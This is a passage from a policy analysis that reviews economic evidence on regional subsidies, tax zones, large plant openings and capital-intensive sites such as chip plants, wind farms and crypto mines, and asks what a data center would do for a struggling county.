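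In the 1960s and 1970s, jobs displaced from nearby municipalities accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the increase in manufacturing employment, though this displacement later faded. Each lasting job cost about $25,000 in 2011 prices, or $37,600 after allowing for the distortions that subsidies cause. Incoronato and Lattanzio estimate local gains of €86 billion between 1991 and 2011, against total costs of €88 billion. They did not measure losses in the rest of Italy.

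The second kind of place lay along the northern edge of the aided region. Municipalities there received about €7,600 per resident in grants and infrastructure, the same as those bordering the central cities of the industrial areas, but they were much more remote. In 1951 they had 7 workers per square kilometer, compared with 19 near the cities, and they were on average 540 meters higher. They also had fewer educated residents. Factory employment rose while the subsidies lasted, but service employment never responded. By 2011 the gain in total employment had faded, wages were no higher than just outside the aided region, and education had not improved.

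This supports the idea of absorptive capacity, though it does not prove it: a place needs skills, suppliers and capable institutions before outside money can produce lasting growth. The industrial areas also had consortia of local authorities that planned the investments, and the government had publicly committed to building hubs there. Either might explain part of the difference. But the result counts against the claim that a data center can revive a remote county, because the lasting gains were in the suburbs of large cities. Those suburbs were poor by Italian standards, but they were close to workers, customers and firms.

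### Gains that faded with European funding

The European Union's regional funds run on a similar scale. Under the main scheme, Objective 1, a region qualified if its output per person was below 75 percent of the EU average. In *Going NUTS*, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2009) compared regions on either side of that threshold. In an earlier version, they found that the money raised economic growth but not employment, though they still judged it worth the cost.

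The growth did not last long. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2018), in *Effects of EU Regional Policy*, tracked the funds through four budget periods, from 1989 to 2013, and found that regions grew more slowly when they lost Objective 1 status. We would expect this if much of the extra output came from the spending itself. As with a data center's construction boom, building a road raises local output during construction, but the gains continue only if firms then use what was built.

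*The heterogeneous causal effects of the EU's Cohesion Fund* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a separate EU fund. It uses matrix completion, which draws on patterns across all regions and years to predict how each region would have done without the money. The fund lastingly raised output and investment, with most of the gains in the first seven years. Poorer regions benefited more, which seems to contradict the Italian result.

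The two results may be compatible. Output and investment can rise without more jobs, as the Objective 1 results show, while Incoronato and Lattanzio measured employment, wages and skills. Scale also matters, because a poor EU region can still contain a city with a university and hundreds of suppliers, which a mountain village does not have. The Cohesion Fund study also found that returns diminish once payments pass a certain level. We would expect this if absorptive capacity is limited, since a region has only so many engineers, contractors and officials to put money to use.

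Italy began a national strategy for its most remote places, called "inner areas," in the EU's 2014–2020 budget period. According to *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026), research on its effects is only beginning to emerge. A 2025 evaluation found more business sites in the short term and some benefit to neighboring municipalities. It will take years to learn whether those gains last.

### When the company spends the money elsewhere

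Japan's Technopolis program, which the government rolled out between 1984 and 1989, is the closest of these cases to the tax breaks that American states give data centers. It tried to start high-tech industry in outlying regions by letting manufacturers deduct more of the cost of new buildings and equipment early, at rates as high as 30 percent. A company that built a ¥10 billion factory could deduct up to ¥3 billion from its taxable profit early instead of over many years, which gave it cash sooner.

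LaPoint and Sakabe (2021) found in *Place-Based Policies and the Geography of Corporate Investment* that companies with plants in the eligible areas used the cash to hire and invest. Companies that were short of cash or relied heavily on buildings responded more. But these companies increased employment more outside the eligible areas than inside them. There were no positive spillovers to other industries in the eligible areas, and those industries' non-real-estate investment fell.

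LaPoint and Sakabe conclude that it is difficult to target aid at one place through a company that operates in many places. This applies strongly to hyperscale companies, which have sites all over the world. When a state waives the sales tax on a company's servers, nothing obliges the company to spend the savings in that state, let alone in the host county. Large technology companies are also rarely short of cash, so a tax break is less likely to change their decisions than it was to change those of the Japanese manufacturers that responded most.

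### What a data center shares with the lasting cases

The lasting gains in the Tennessee Valley and the wartime counties came with many jobs for ordinary workers, which a data center does not provide. Garin (2025), in *Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?*, reviews the wartime plants alongside more recent industrial projects and concludes that residents benefit most when a project lets them learn skills and move up to better jobs. Wartime production happened to need workers who could advance this way, but Garin suspects that modern projects usually do not. Data center technicians may well have good careers, but there are few of them.

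Capital-intensive industries can bring lasting local benefits, as they did in Italy, where grants went disproportionately to chemicals and metals. The benefits lasted because the factories employed enough skilled people to supply other firms with workers and bought services nearby. A data center also employs skilled people, and some of them will leave for local firms. But if 10 percent of the 150 workers in the hypothetical county changed employers each year, that would be 15 people, and many of them would probably go to another data center. The owner is also likely to buy most of its software, legal work and consulting through offices in other cities.

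Longer programmes did not always produce longer-lasting gains. The municipalities on the edge of Italy's aided region had access to subsidies for decades and still lost their gains. The wartime plants took only a few years to build, but most of them kept operating after the war. A data center might also run for decades if its owner keeps replacing the servers. Its 150 jobs would then last too, but they would still be too few to generate much other economic activity.

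A data center's clearest advantage for a region is the tax base it adds, and a larger tax base was behind Germany's lasting gains. But population and employment also grew in the German regions, so local governments there were improving places that were already attracting firms.

### Power lines and fiber as shared infrastructure

Supporters of data centers can reply that the TVA transformed a region with electricity, and that a data center also brings substations, transmission lines and fiber-optic cable that other firms can use. Roads, power networks and industrial parks were central to the lasting gains in Germany too. If a data center leaves a county with better infrastructure, its small payroll may matter less.

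One weakness of the comparison with the TVA is that the TVA produced electricity, while a data center consumes it. The TVA sold most of its power inside the region, to city utilities and cooperatives, at reduced rates. Whether a data center leaves any power for others depends on how much capacity the utility builds. If a campus needs 400 MW and the utility builds connections for 500 MW, the other 100 MW could supply a large industrial park. If the utility builds for exactly 400 MW, nobody else benefits until the campus shrinks or closes.

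Cheap electricity may also have done less for the Tennessee Valley than its reputation suggests. Kline and Moretti could not separate the effects of the dams from those of the roads, canal and schools. They cite a 2011 study in which Carl Kitchens found that TVA power contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturing output. Kitchens compared counties closer to the dams with others in the same state, so he could have missed benefits that reached a whole state. Even so, his results give little support to the idea that power alone brings industry.

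Fiber is easier to share, because a cable contains many strands and one customer's traffic doesn't have to slow another's. But companies choose sites that already have access to long-distance fiber, so the new cable may often be only a short link from an existing route to the campus, which adds little to what the county already had nearby.

Infrastructure that is open to everyone still needs users. Municipalities on the edge of Italy's aided region received more infrastructure money per resident than the suburbs of the industrial areas (about €3,100 compared with €2,600) but had no lasting gain in employment. A struggling county with few firms could likewise end up with a new substation that has no large customers besides the data center.

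The reply is more convincing when the county plans for those other customers from the start. It could require the utility to build spare capacity, and it could use the data center's taxes to prepare industrial land next to the new lines. The German border districts and the Italian consortia did something similar. But such a plan would require money and skilled officials, which many struggling counties lack.

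## Evaluations of large plant openings, tax zones and company subsidies

American governments rarely try to rebuild a whole region as the TVA did. They far more often subsidize companies or create tax zones, and a company building a data center may be able to benefit from both. Studies of earlier subsidies and zones are therefore relevant to the choices officials now face, although most of these studies cover factories and small businesses.

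### What a large plant does for its neighbors

The most favorable evidence on winning a large employer comes from *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010). The paper studies 47 factory openings from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, with 73 runner-up counties for comparison. The cases come from "Million Dollar Plants," a regular feature in the corporate property magazine *Site Selection*. Each article described how a company had chosen the site for a big new plant, and usually named one or two counties it had rejected at the last stage.

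They measured total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials, rather than the number of jobs. They measured it at plants that were already in the county. A plant that makes 112 units from inputs that used to yield 100 has raised its productivity by 12 percent.

In the seven years before the openings, productivity at existing plants moved in much the same way in winning and runner-up counties. Five years after, it was about 12 percent higher in the winning counties, which meant about $430 million a year in extra output from existing plants in the average winning county. Productivity kept falling in the runner-up counties but levelled off in the winning ones, so a before-and-after comparison of the winning counties alone would have shown almost no effect.

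Productivity rose mainly at plants similar to the new one. Plants in the same broad industry became about 17 percent more productive, while those in other industries gained about 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Spillovers were also larger between industries that often exchange workers or use similar technology. Buying from the new plant or selling to it seemed to make little difference. These results are discouraging for data centers, which have few workers to exchange with other firms and, in a struggling county, probably no similar firms nearby.

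Outcomes also varied widely around the average. Greenstone and colleagues could report separate estimates for 45 of the openings, and 18 of them were negative. Nine of the negative estimates and 13 of the positive ones were statistically significant. The 12 percent figure also gives more weight to plants with more output. When every plant counted equally, the productivity gain after five years was less than 1 percent and could easily have been zero. Local wages rose by 2.7 percent, which helps workers but raises costs for employers whose productivity did not rise.

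### Why later estimates are smaller

Carlianne Patrick, an economist at Georgia State University, doubted that the runners-up named in *Site Selection* magazine were the right comparison. The magazine relies on state and local development agencies for advertising, and its main readers work in economic development. Patrick's *Identifying the Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities* (2013) compared the winners with the runners-up and with nearby counties that shared the characteristics known to affect productivity.

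When Patrick compared counties that won a large plant with the runners-up, the plants raised manufacturing output and the number of firms, but not wages or employment growth. The gains were smaller in the comparison with nearby counties. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, supported using the nearby counties. The published version, *Identifying The Local Economic Development Effects Of Million Dollar Facilities* (2016), concludes that a large plant brings a modest increase in economic activity but no fiscal surplus, meaning no extra money for lower taxes or better services.

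Greenstone and Moretti had reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier paper. They found that property values in winning counties rose 1.1 percent relative to their previous trend, and took this as evidence that subsidies had not made residents worse off. Both findings can be true. Greenstone and Moretti suggest that states may have paid part of the subsidies, in which case local homeowners would gain at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere in the state.

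Patrick returned to the productivity result with Mark Partridge in a 2020 presentation, *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*. They used confidential census data to repeat the original analysis and then extend it to many more openings.

| Openings | Comparison counties | Productivity gain at existing plants after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases, as first published | Runners-up | 12% |
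| Original cases, repeated | Runners-up | 8.8% |
| Original cases, repeated | Matched counties | about 17% |
| About 100 large openings, 1982–1993 | Matched counties | 3.7%, not distinguishable from zero |
| About 550 large openings, 1982–1997 | Matched counties | 2.0% |
| 500 randomly chosen new plants | Matched counties | 1.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The productivity estimate fell when Patrick and Partridge added other openings, so the original 47 seem to have been unusual. The choice of comparison counties does not explain the drop, because replacing the runners-up with matched counties made the estimate for the original 47 larger.

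They trace the original result to an even smaller group of plants, in counties that won one contest and lost another. The model compares each plant with itself over time, so it can separate the effect of being in a winning county from the plant's permanent traits only where the county's status changes. Few counties changed status, because the average county appeared only 1.09 times in the original study.

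None of the five-year estimates was statistically significant when every plant counted equally. Plants that expect a good year also hire more people and buy more materials, which makes it hard to tell how much output those inputs produce. When Patrick and Partridge corrected for this, the gain in the original cases fell to 2.7 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A working paper that followed, *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence* (2022), finds little evidence that the average heavily subsidized plant makes its neighbors much more productive. Twenty years after an opening, winning counties still had a somewhat larger share of national manufacturing, but not because new businesses had opened. A county can therefore keep a large plant for decades without attracting the new firms that officials usually hope for.

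Giroud and colleagues found that plant openings raised productivity at both nearby and distant plants. They estimate that the local effect is greater in less developed regions, but that the gain for the whole country is greatest when the plant goes to a well-developed region, because firms there have more links to plants elsewhere. So a county in decline may have good reason to want a plant that a national government would rather see in a thriving city.

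*Who Benefits from Million Dollar Plants?* compares counties that won plants announced between 2000 and 2015 with the runner-up counties. The plants increased employment in their own industries after about nine years, but people from outside the county took the new jobs. People who already lived in the winning counties were no more likely to have a job than residents of the runner-up counties.

### Empowerment zones and enterprise zones

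Tax zones can deal with this problem directly by paying employers to hire local people. Starting in 1994, the federal Empowerment Zones did this in poor neighborhoods of six cities: Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York, and Philadelphia (with neighboring Camden). The average zone covered 10 square miles and had about 113,000 residents, 48 percent of whom were poor. Employers received a tax credit of up to 20 percent of the first $15,000 they paid each worker who lived and worked in the zone. The credit was worth up to $3,000 a year per worker, in neighborhoods where the average worker earned about $16,000. Each zone also qualified for $100 million in federal grants for purposes such as business loans, training and housing.

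*Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy* (Busso, Gregory and Kline, 2013) compared these neighborhoods with others that local governments had nominated for the program but that lost the competition or became zones only in later rounds. These are good comparisons because local officials had considered all of them poor enough and promising enough to nominate.

Employment in the zones rose by 12 to 21 percent compared with the comparison neighborhoods. Weekly wages for residents who worked in their own zone rose by roughly 8 to 13 percent. Few people moved in and rents barely changed, so the gains did not go to landlords. Busso and colleagues estimated the wage gains at about $296 million a year. Federal spending on the credits and grants was about $850 per resident over the first six years.

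The results are encouraging, but they come from only six zones, and the estimates are imprecise. Private investors and other funders may also have put in up to $3 billion alongside the federal money, although auditors doubted that figure. In addition, cities with powerful members of Congress may have been more likely to win a zone. When Andrew Hanson (2009) used this influence as an instrument, the employment gain found in a straightforward comparison with rejected applicants was no longer statistically significant.

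California's state program resembled the federal one but had much worse results. It grew from 10 zones in 1986 to 42. Its largest benefit was a credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, worth half of their eligible wages in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that. When the minimum wage was $6 an hour, an employer who hired someone full-time at $9 an hour could claim $9,000 in the first year, three times the maximum federal credit.

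Neumark and Kolko (2010), in *Do enterprise zones create jobs?*, found that California's enterprise zone program did not increase employment or shift jobs toward low-paid workers. This is a strong null result because they mapped the zones street by street and located nearly every business in the state. Earlier researchers had often used zip codes or census tracts, which include many businesses outside the zones and so tend to hide any effect. Neumark and Kolko compared the zones with a narrow strip just outside them and with areas that joined the same zones later.

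One possible reason such a generous credit did so little is that employers claimed it for people they would have hired anyway. California also did little to screen out weak zones. In the 2006 application round, 25 places competed for 23 openings, and officials merged some of the bids so that every applicant got in. The state had never removed a zone for poor performance.

*Do Some Enterprise Zones Create Jobs?*, by Kolko and Neumark, combined the employment data with a survey of zone managers. It found more favorable effects in zones with less manufacturing and in zones whose managers did more marketing and outreach. Effects were less favorable where managers put more effort into helping firms claim hiring credits. These results suggest that a zone's staff can matter as much as its tax rates, but they don't prove that outreach creates jobs, because energetic managers may work in places with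 better prospects.

### Opportunity Zones

Opportunity Zones, which Congress created in 2017, subsidize investment in designated low-income census tracts, regardless of how many people a project employs. An investor who has made a profit on shares or property can put it into a fund that invests in these tracts and pay the tax on that profit later. If the investor keeps the new investment for at least ten years, its growth is free of federal capital gains tax. If $10 million grows to $20 million, an investor who would otherwise pay 20 percent tax on the gain saves $2 million.

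Studies of Opportunity Zones reach different results, partly because they measure different things. *The Effect of Capital Gains Taxes on Business Creation and Employment* (Arefeva, Davis and colleagues, 2024) measured jobs located in the zones and found that, in metropolitan areas, employment grew by 3 to 4.5 percentage points more than in comparable tracts. *The Impacts of Opportunity Zones on Zone Residents* (Freedman, Khanna and Neumark, 2023) studied the people who live in the zones and found little or no improvement in their employment, earnings or poverty. Both findings can be right if commuters filled the new jobs, as often happens in an area as small as a census tract.

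The 2025 tax law made Opportunity Zones permanent. Governors must propose a new set of tracts every ten years, and the first new map takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law lowered the main income limit for a tract from 80 to 70 percent of the median in the surrounding area. It also increased the benefit for rural investment. Investors who keep their money in a rural fund for five years pay no tax on 30 percent of their original profit, compared with 10 percent for other funds.

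The rural bonus could make remote data center sites more attractive. It is hard to tell how many data centers have already used the zones, because the original law required little reporting on what the investments funded. The tax exemption for growth in value would mainly benefit whoever owns the land and buildings. Land with a large power connection may be worth much more after ten years, but the servers, which account for most of the cost, will be worth very little.

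### Who gets company subsidies

States and cities spend far more on business incentives than on tax zones. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, estimates that tax incentives have tripled since the 1990s and account for about $46 billion of the roughly $60 billion that state and local governments spend on economic development. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) found that in 2014 incentives cost the typical state nearly 40 percent as much as it collected in corporate tax.

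The largest subsidy deals are with single companies, usually for big sites in manufacturing, technology or high-skilled services. In one dataset, the average deal is worth $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. Some cost much more per job. In 2008, Tennessee offered Volkswagen over $500 million to build a $1 billion factory in Chattanooga with 2,000 workers, which is more than $250,000 per job.

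Poorer places offer companies bigger incentives and spend more per job, but companies tend to accept deals from counties that are richer, larger and more urban than average. Glazer and Kumamoto (2020) found something similar when they studied how companies choose among finalists. The companies favored states with low corporate taxes, weak unions and, surprisingly, small incentives. The preference for small incentives probably arises because places with other disadvantages have to offer more, and the extra money often isn't enough to make up for them.

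Slattery and Zidar found some evidence that attracting a company increases employment directly, but no strong evidence that it increases growth in the wider local economy. They also found that subsidies have become less closely tied to how much a company invests. Politics may be one reason, since a plant opening is good publicity for a governor and the cost is spread over many years and taxpayers. In New Jersey, investigators found that lobbying and corruption had inflated subsidy deals.

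### The but-for rate and the real cost of a job

The but-for rate is the share of subsidized investments that companies would have made elsewhere, or not at all, without the subsidy. Bartik's 2018 research review, *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, puts the rate for typical incentives at 2 to 25 percent, so at least three quarters of subsidized companies would have made much the same decision without the money. Nonprofit Quarterly reports a later estimate by Bartik that only 10 to 15 percent of the new jobs result from the incentive, so 12 percent is a reasonable central figure.

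A low rate makes sense, because companies also care about wages, skills, transport and land, which can matter more than a tax break. But the estimates are rough. Bartik concedes that the research is "not as rigorous as one might hope," a remark that *Estimating the Influence of Incentives* (2020) quotes. Many researchers never observe a company's decision, so they infer the effect of the incentive by comparing job growth afterwards. Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate the rate. Officials who ask the companies are even more likely to overestimate it, since a company that admits the money made no difference may not get any next time.

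A low but-for rate raises the cost of each job a subsidy brings in. Suppose a state gives $10 million in cash to each of 100 companies, and each creates 100 jobs. The state spends $1 billion and announces 10,000 jobs, which is $100,000 per job. If the but-for rate is 12 percent, 88 of the companies would have come anyway. The money brought in only 1,200 jobs, at about $833,000 each instead of $100,000.

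Tax waivers cost the state slightly less than cash. It loses only the $880 million that 88 of the companies would have paid anyway, because the other 12 would not have come without the waivers and so would have paid no tax. That is $733,000 for each job the waivers cause, a little over seven times the announced figure.

Applied to Slattery and Zidar's average deal of $160 million for 1,500 jobs, and treating it as cash, the same calculation gives:

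| But-for rate | Jobs the subsidy causes | Cost per job caused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | $107,000 |
| 25% | 375 | $427,000 |
| 12% | 180 | $889,000 |
| 2% | 30 | $5.3 million |

These figures leave out the additional local jobs that the new jobs create. Osman and Kemeny's multiplier of half an additional job per direct job lowers the cost per job at 12 percent from $889,000 to $593,000, which is still far more than a government could plausibly recover in taxes from one worker. Even with Moretti's larger multiplier, a $180 million sales tax waiver for the hypothetical data center would cost about $3.4 million per job it caused.

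The same reasoning shows when a tax waiver pays for itself. Suppose a company would normally pay a county $20 million over the life of a deal, and the county waives half. The county loses $10 million if the company would have come anyway and gains $10 million if it would not have. Over many such deals, the county breaks even only if half of the companies come because of the waiver. A waiver therefore raises revenue only if the but-for rate is higher than the share of the tax waived. At a but-for rate of 12 percent, the county could waive at most 12 percent of the tax without losing money, and less if the company needs new roads or other services.

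The 12 percent but-for rate does not apply to every deal, because a bigger subsidy should change more decisions. Tennessee's offer to Volkswagen was worth half the cost of the factory and may well have been decisive. Slattery and Zidar report that Slattery's earlier work found that subsidies affect where the largest establishments locate, while Mast found limited effects from tax exemptions for companies moving within New York State. Data center exemptions can also be large relative to a company's local costs, so their but-for rate could be well above average.

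Even a subsidy that changes a company's decision may create no jobs nationally. If Tennessee's money attracted a factory that would otherwise have gone to another state, the but-for rate for Tennessee is 100 percent, but the national gain is close to zero. A national gain is more likely where many people are out of work, but the largest subsidies don't reliably go to such places.

### Help for smaller firms

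The effect of British regional grants depended on the size of the company. The government offered firms in disadvantaged areas money toward new investment, and European Union rules capped the share of the cost it could cover in each area. When the EU redrew its map of eligible areas, the cap rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to how any individual firm was doing. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) used these changes to measure the grants' effect.

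Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 percent, entirely at small firms. Large companies took the money without increasing their activity, and productivity did not rise at firms of any size. Small firms probably responded because they struggle to borrow, so a grant lets them make investments they could not otherwise afford. A large company can already pay for any project it considers worthwhile. Japan's Technopolis tax breaks followed a similar pattern. A subsidy might still affect which county a hyperscale company chooses, but it is unlikely to lead the company to build more.

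Governments can also help smaller businesses with services instead of cash. A state might pay a community college to train workers for a particular employer, or send an engineer to help a small manufacturer reorganize production. Bartik argues in *Making Sense of Incentives* (2019) that services like these create jobs much more cheaply than tax breaks. One reason is that many small firms do not know what help they need or cannot buy it in small amounts, whereas a large company has its own trainers and engineers.

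The average company subsidy costs $889,000 for each job it causes. A training program that spends $5,000 on each worker would cost less per job if it led to more than one additional job for every 178 people it trained.

Empowerment Zones provide some indirect support. The zones spent $139 million of their first $386 million in federal grants on advising local businesses and helping them get loans and other capital. This may have contributed to the rise in employment, but Busso and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the hiring credit. The California zones whose managers did more outreach also had better results, but it is similarly unclear whether the outreach caused them.

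Services have limits too. A small firm that grows by taking customers from local competitors adds no jobs to the town, so services are most useful for firms that sell outside the area. A county that has lost most of its employers may have only a few of those. Services also give governors no single opening day to attend, and a training program can't quickly spend $160 million, the cost of an average deal.

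## Evidence from other sites with much capital and few workers

A factory usually employs far more people than a data center of the same cost, so studies of large plants are an imperfect guide. Wind farms and cryptocurrency mines (warehouses of computers that earn digital coins by processing transactions) are closer to data centers in staffing. Dams need big crews only during construction, and oil and gas wells and chip plants cost a great deal per worker. The table compares these sites with the hypothetical 100 MW data center and includes Amazon warehouses as a labor-intensive contrast.

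| Site | Permanent staff | Construction | Payments to the area | Local resources | Length of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | About 150 | Thousands of workers, briefly | Property tax, unless the county waives it | Uses a lot of power, sometimes water | Decades for the building, about three to seven years for servers |
| Crypto mine | Often under 10 | Small | Modest taxes | Uses a lot of power | Until mining stops paying |
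| Wind farm | Very few | Short | Property tax, rent for land | Uses land, supplies power | Decades |
| Dam | Few | Large, over several years | Depends on the owner | Floods land, supplies power | Many decades |
| Shale wells | Many during drilling, few afterwards | Continues while drilling pays | Royalties, wages, taxes | Strains water, roads and housing | Output falls quickly without new wells |
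| Chip plant | Thousands | Large, over several years | Wages, property tax | Uses a lot of power and water | Decades |
| Amazon warehouse | Many | Short | Mostly wages | Uses land and roads | Decades |

### Jobs at and around the site

Chip plants are the closest to AI data centers in scale. TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s to Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) uses synthetic difference-in-differences to estimate how employment there would have developed without the plants. This method combines comparison counties much as synthetic control does, but also gives more weight to the past quarters that best predict later ones. For each industry, Wu and Liu used the 40 counties closest in size, excluding Maricopa's neighbors because the plants might have affected them too.

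In 2025, four years after TSMC broke ground, the county had an estimated 26,500 more jobs than it would have had without the plants, equal to roughly 1.5 percent of its earlier employment. Construction accounted for about 14,900 of them and supplier industries for the other 11,600. More than 80 percent of the supplier jobs over the whole period were in wholesale trade and technical services, such as engineering. Employment in chip manufacturing did not measurably grow. TSMC had more than 3,000 workers at its plant by early 2025, but Intel was cutting staff at the same time, so a county without a shrinking employer would have shown more job growth.

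Wu and Liu think specialized suppliers move their production only once local demand covers the cost of a new factory. Until then, the suppliers import their goods and hire salespeople and technicians nearby. Arizona's imports of chemicals, machinery and metal products from Taiwan did rise relative to other states after 2021.

The chip industry spends about $100,000 per worker each year on equipment and buildings, compared with $16,000 across all manufacturing. A data center spends far more per worker. If the owner of the hypothetical facility replaced its $3 billion of computing hardware every five years, the hardware alone would cost $4 million a year for each of the 150 workers. Suppliers also have less reason to move near a data center than near a chip plant, because servers arrive finished, whereas a chip plant uses up chemicals and parts every day.

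So Maricopa is a good guide to the pattern of jobs a data center would create, with many in construction and few at the site, but it probably overstates how many would last. The county had about 1.7 million jobs and an existing chip industry before the investment, so it could fill locally many roles that a rural county would have to fill from elsewhere. The estimates also come from a single county during the recovery from the pandemic, and under a stricter statistical test, the gain was distinguishable from zero in only one of the eight supplier industries.

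The jobs were also expensive. Federal grants came to about $550,000 per job in 2025, or nearly $1 million with tax credits included, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 in earlier research on stimulus spending. Less than a quarter of the investment had happened by then, so the cost per job should fall as more plants open. Congress also cared more about a secure supply of chips than about jobs.

Amazon's warehouses hire many people without college degrees, the kind of hiring residents of struggling regions often hope for, but even they may add little to total employment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Opening of an Amazon fulfillment center does not increase overall local employment* found that in 25 states, warehouse employment rose by 30 percent within two years of an opening, but total employment in the county did not rise. Evan Cunningham, an economist then at the University of Minnesota,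 found that across whole metropolitan areas, Amazon's arrival raised the share of people with jobs by 1 percentage point and average wages by 0.7 percent (reported in Reason, 2024). Some employment also shifted out of retail and wholesale trade. In Italy, Tramontano, Cirillo and Guarascio (2025), in *How Amazon Shapes Local Labour Markets*, found a net loss of jobs and pay, particularly near delivery stations.

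A finished data center would neither draw many workers away from local shops nor offer many of them a better job.

### Money paid into the community

Shale oil and gas drilling is capital-heavy, but it can pay local people royalties as well as wages when they own part of what is extracted. Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote (2017), in *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*, estimated that each $1 million of new production brings a county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. Within 100 miles, the figures are $257,000 and $286,000.

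That is 21 cents on the dollar for the county. The hypothetical data center costs about $850 million a year to own and run, and its payroll and property tax total $29 million, or about 3 cents on the dollar. The shale figure may be somewhat too high because drilling counties tend to be next to each other, so some of the income attributed to a county's own wells came from its neighbors' wells (James and Smith 2020). Even half the shale figure would be three times the data center's share.

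Whether that money makes residents better off depends on what else changes. Alexander Bartik, Currie and colleagues (2019), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing*, compared counties over the same shale formation, some with rock well suited to fracking and some without. The thickness and depth of the rock have nothing to do with how a county's economy was doing, so this avoids much of the siting problem that makes data centers hard to study. (This Bartik is not the Timothy Bartik who studies business incentives.)

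Counties with geology suited to fracking gained 3.7 to 5.5 percent in employment and 3.3 to 6.1 percent in total income, according to the American Economic Association's *Weighing the impacts of fracking* (2019). House prices rose 5.7 percent, and rents rose 2.7 percent in the 2016 version of the paper. Local government revenue rose 15.5 percent and spending 12.9 percent, so budgets improved slightly even with a 20 percent increase in public safety spending.

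Fewer people moved in than such large pay rises should have attracted. The researchers inferred that life in these counties had become worse in other ways, such as more noise, traffic and crime, and valued the loss at about $1,400 per household a year. After subtracting this loss, they estimated an average gain of about $2,500 per household, but the gain ranged from roughly zero to more than $10,000 across ten shale regions.

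These averages don't show whether the higher incomes went to existing residents. *Do Prior Residents Benefit from Energy Booms?* (Han, Winters and Betz, 2026) tested this by linking census records to people's county of birth. It compared people born in rural counties that later had heavy fracking with people born in rural counties far from any. The first group earned over 8 percent more at the peak of the boom, wherever they then lived, and workers outside mining gained nearly as much as the rest. Some of the extra pay lasted after drilling fell in 2015, though the gain in employment disappeared. By contrast, *Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less* (Nguyen, 2025) found that in Appalachia, younger, mobile workers, particularly from outside the area, took most of the gains.

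A data center does not pay residents royalties or need drilling crews year after year, so a county should not expect a gain as large as shale drilling brings. Most of the money that reaches people who don't work at a data center comes through taxes, as with a wind farm. Brunner, Hoen and Hyman (2022), in *School district revenue shocks, resource allocations, and student achievement*, studied every American wind installation from 1995 to 2016. They compared 724 school districts that got turbines with about 10,400 that did not, before and after the turbines started running.

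Where wind farms were built, local revenue rose by about $870 per pupil, or 15 percent. The effect on unemployment was essentially zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.1 percentage points.

Gains varied widely between districts. The median district with turbines gained only $140 per pupil, while a district at the 90th percentile of wind capacity per pupil gained about $2,080. If half of the hypothetical data center's $14 million in property tax went to schools with 4,500 pupils, they would receive about $1,560 per pupil, which would be among the larger gains. The county could receive much less if the data center were exempt from property tax. Kansas permanently exempted wind farms, so its school districts typically got little or nothing.

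Districts spent the money mostly on buildings, partly because many states reduce aid to districts that raise more money for day-to-day costs. Capital spending rose 28 percent, while current spending rose 1 percent. Class sizes and teacher salaries barely changed, and test scores did not improve. High school completion in Texas did not improve either. Brunner argues in Berkeley Lab's *Study Sheds Light on Wind Energy Taxes and Schools* that better results would require tax rules that put more of the money into hiring staff. Some residents in Illinois benefited because their districts cut property tax rates.

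Wind revenue grew for several years after the turbines started, probably because tax breaks expired. Iowa, for example, taxes none of a new wind project's cost in the first year, then a share that rises by 5 percentage points a year to 30 percent. Data centers often get temporary exemptions too, but their servers lose value quickly. If an exemption lasts ten years, the county may never tax the first two sets of servers and must rely on the owner still buying new ones when the exemption ends.

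### Electricity and living costs

Cryptocurrency mines resemble data centers most closely in their use of power. In Missoula, Montana, a city commissioner complained in 2019 that one facility with 19 workers was using a third of the county's residential energy. An interviewee told The Daily Yonder (2022) that most mines employ fewer than 10 people to manage their servers and that the companies get large tax breaks.

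Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, measured what cryptomining costs its neighbors in upstate New York, where cold weather and cheap hydropower attracted miners early. When total demand rises there, the grid buys from more expensive power plants, and households and small businesses pay part of the difference. They used the price of Bitcoin as an instrument, because a higher price gives miners a reason to use more power but should not otherwise change how much electricity a family wants.

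The average household paid an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168. Together, households and small businesses across upstate New York paid an extra $296 million a year. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million more in revenue, which offset about 14 percent of the extra cost.

A data center brings in more tax than a crypto mine that uses the same amount of power, because its buildings and equipment cost more. If 12,000 households in the hypothetical county each paid $88 more a year for electricity, the total would be about $1.1 million, far less than the $14 million in property tax. But an electricity market usually covers a whole region. If about 160,000 households each paid $88 more, the total would reach $14 million, and most of those households would be in places that collect none of the tax. So the host county could gain while its region loses. Whether data centers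 raise bills this much depends on how utilities and regulators divide the cost of new lines and power plants.

China's provinces set electricity prices and rarely changed them, so extra demand could cause shortages instead of higher prices. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland Chinese cities where they found evidence of cryptocurrency mining with others where they found none. After mining arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. These large declines may partly reflect other differences between the cities. Data centers can also leave other firms short of power. In 2023 the Norwegian ammunition maker Nammo complained that it could not expand because a TikTok data center was using the available power. The local utility replied that it served customers in the order they had applied.

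Unlike data centers, dams supply power. *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* (Severnini, 2023) compares American counties that got large dams with weighted averages of counties that had suitable rivers but no dam. Dams built before 1950 more than doubled local population density after 50 years, while later dams had modest effects.

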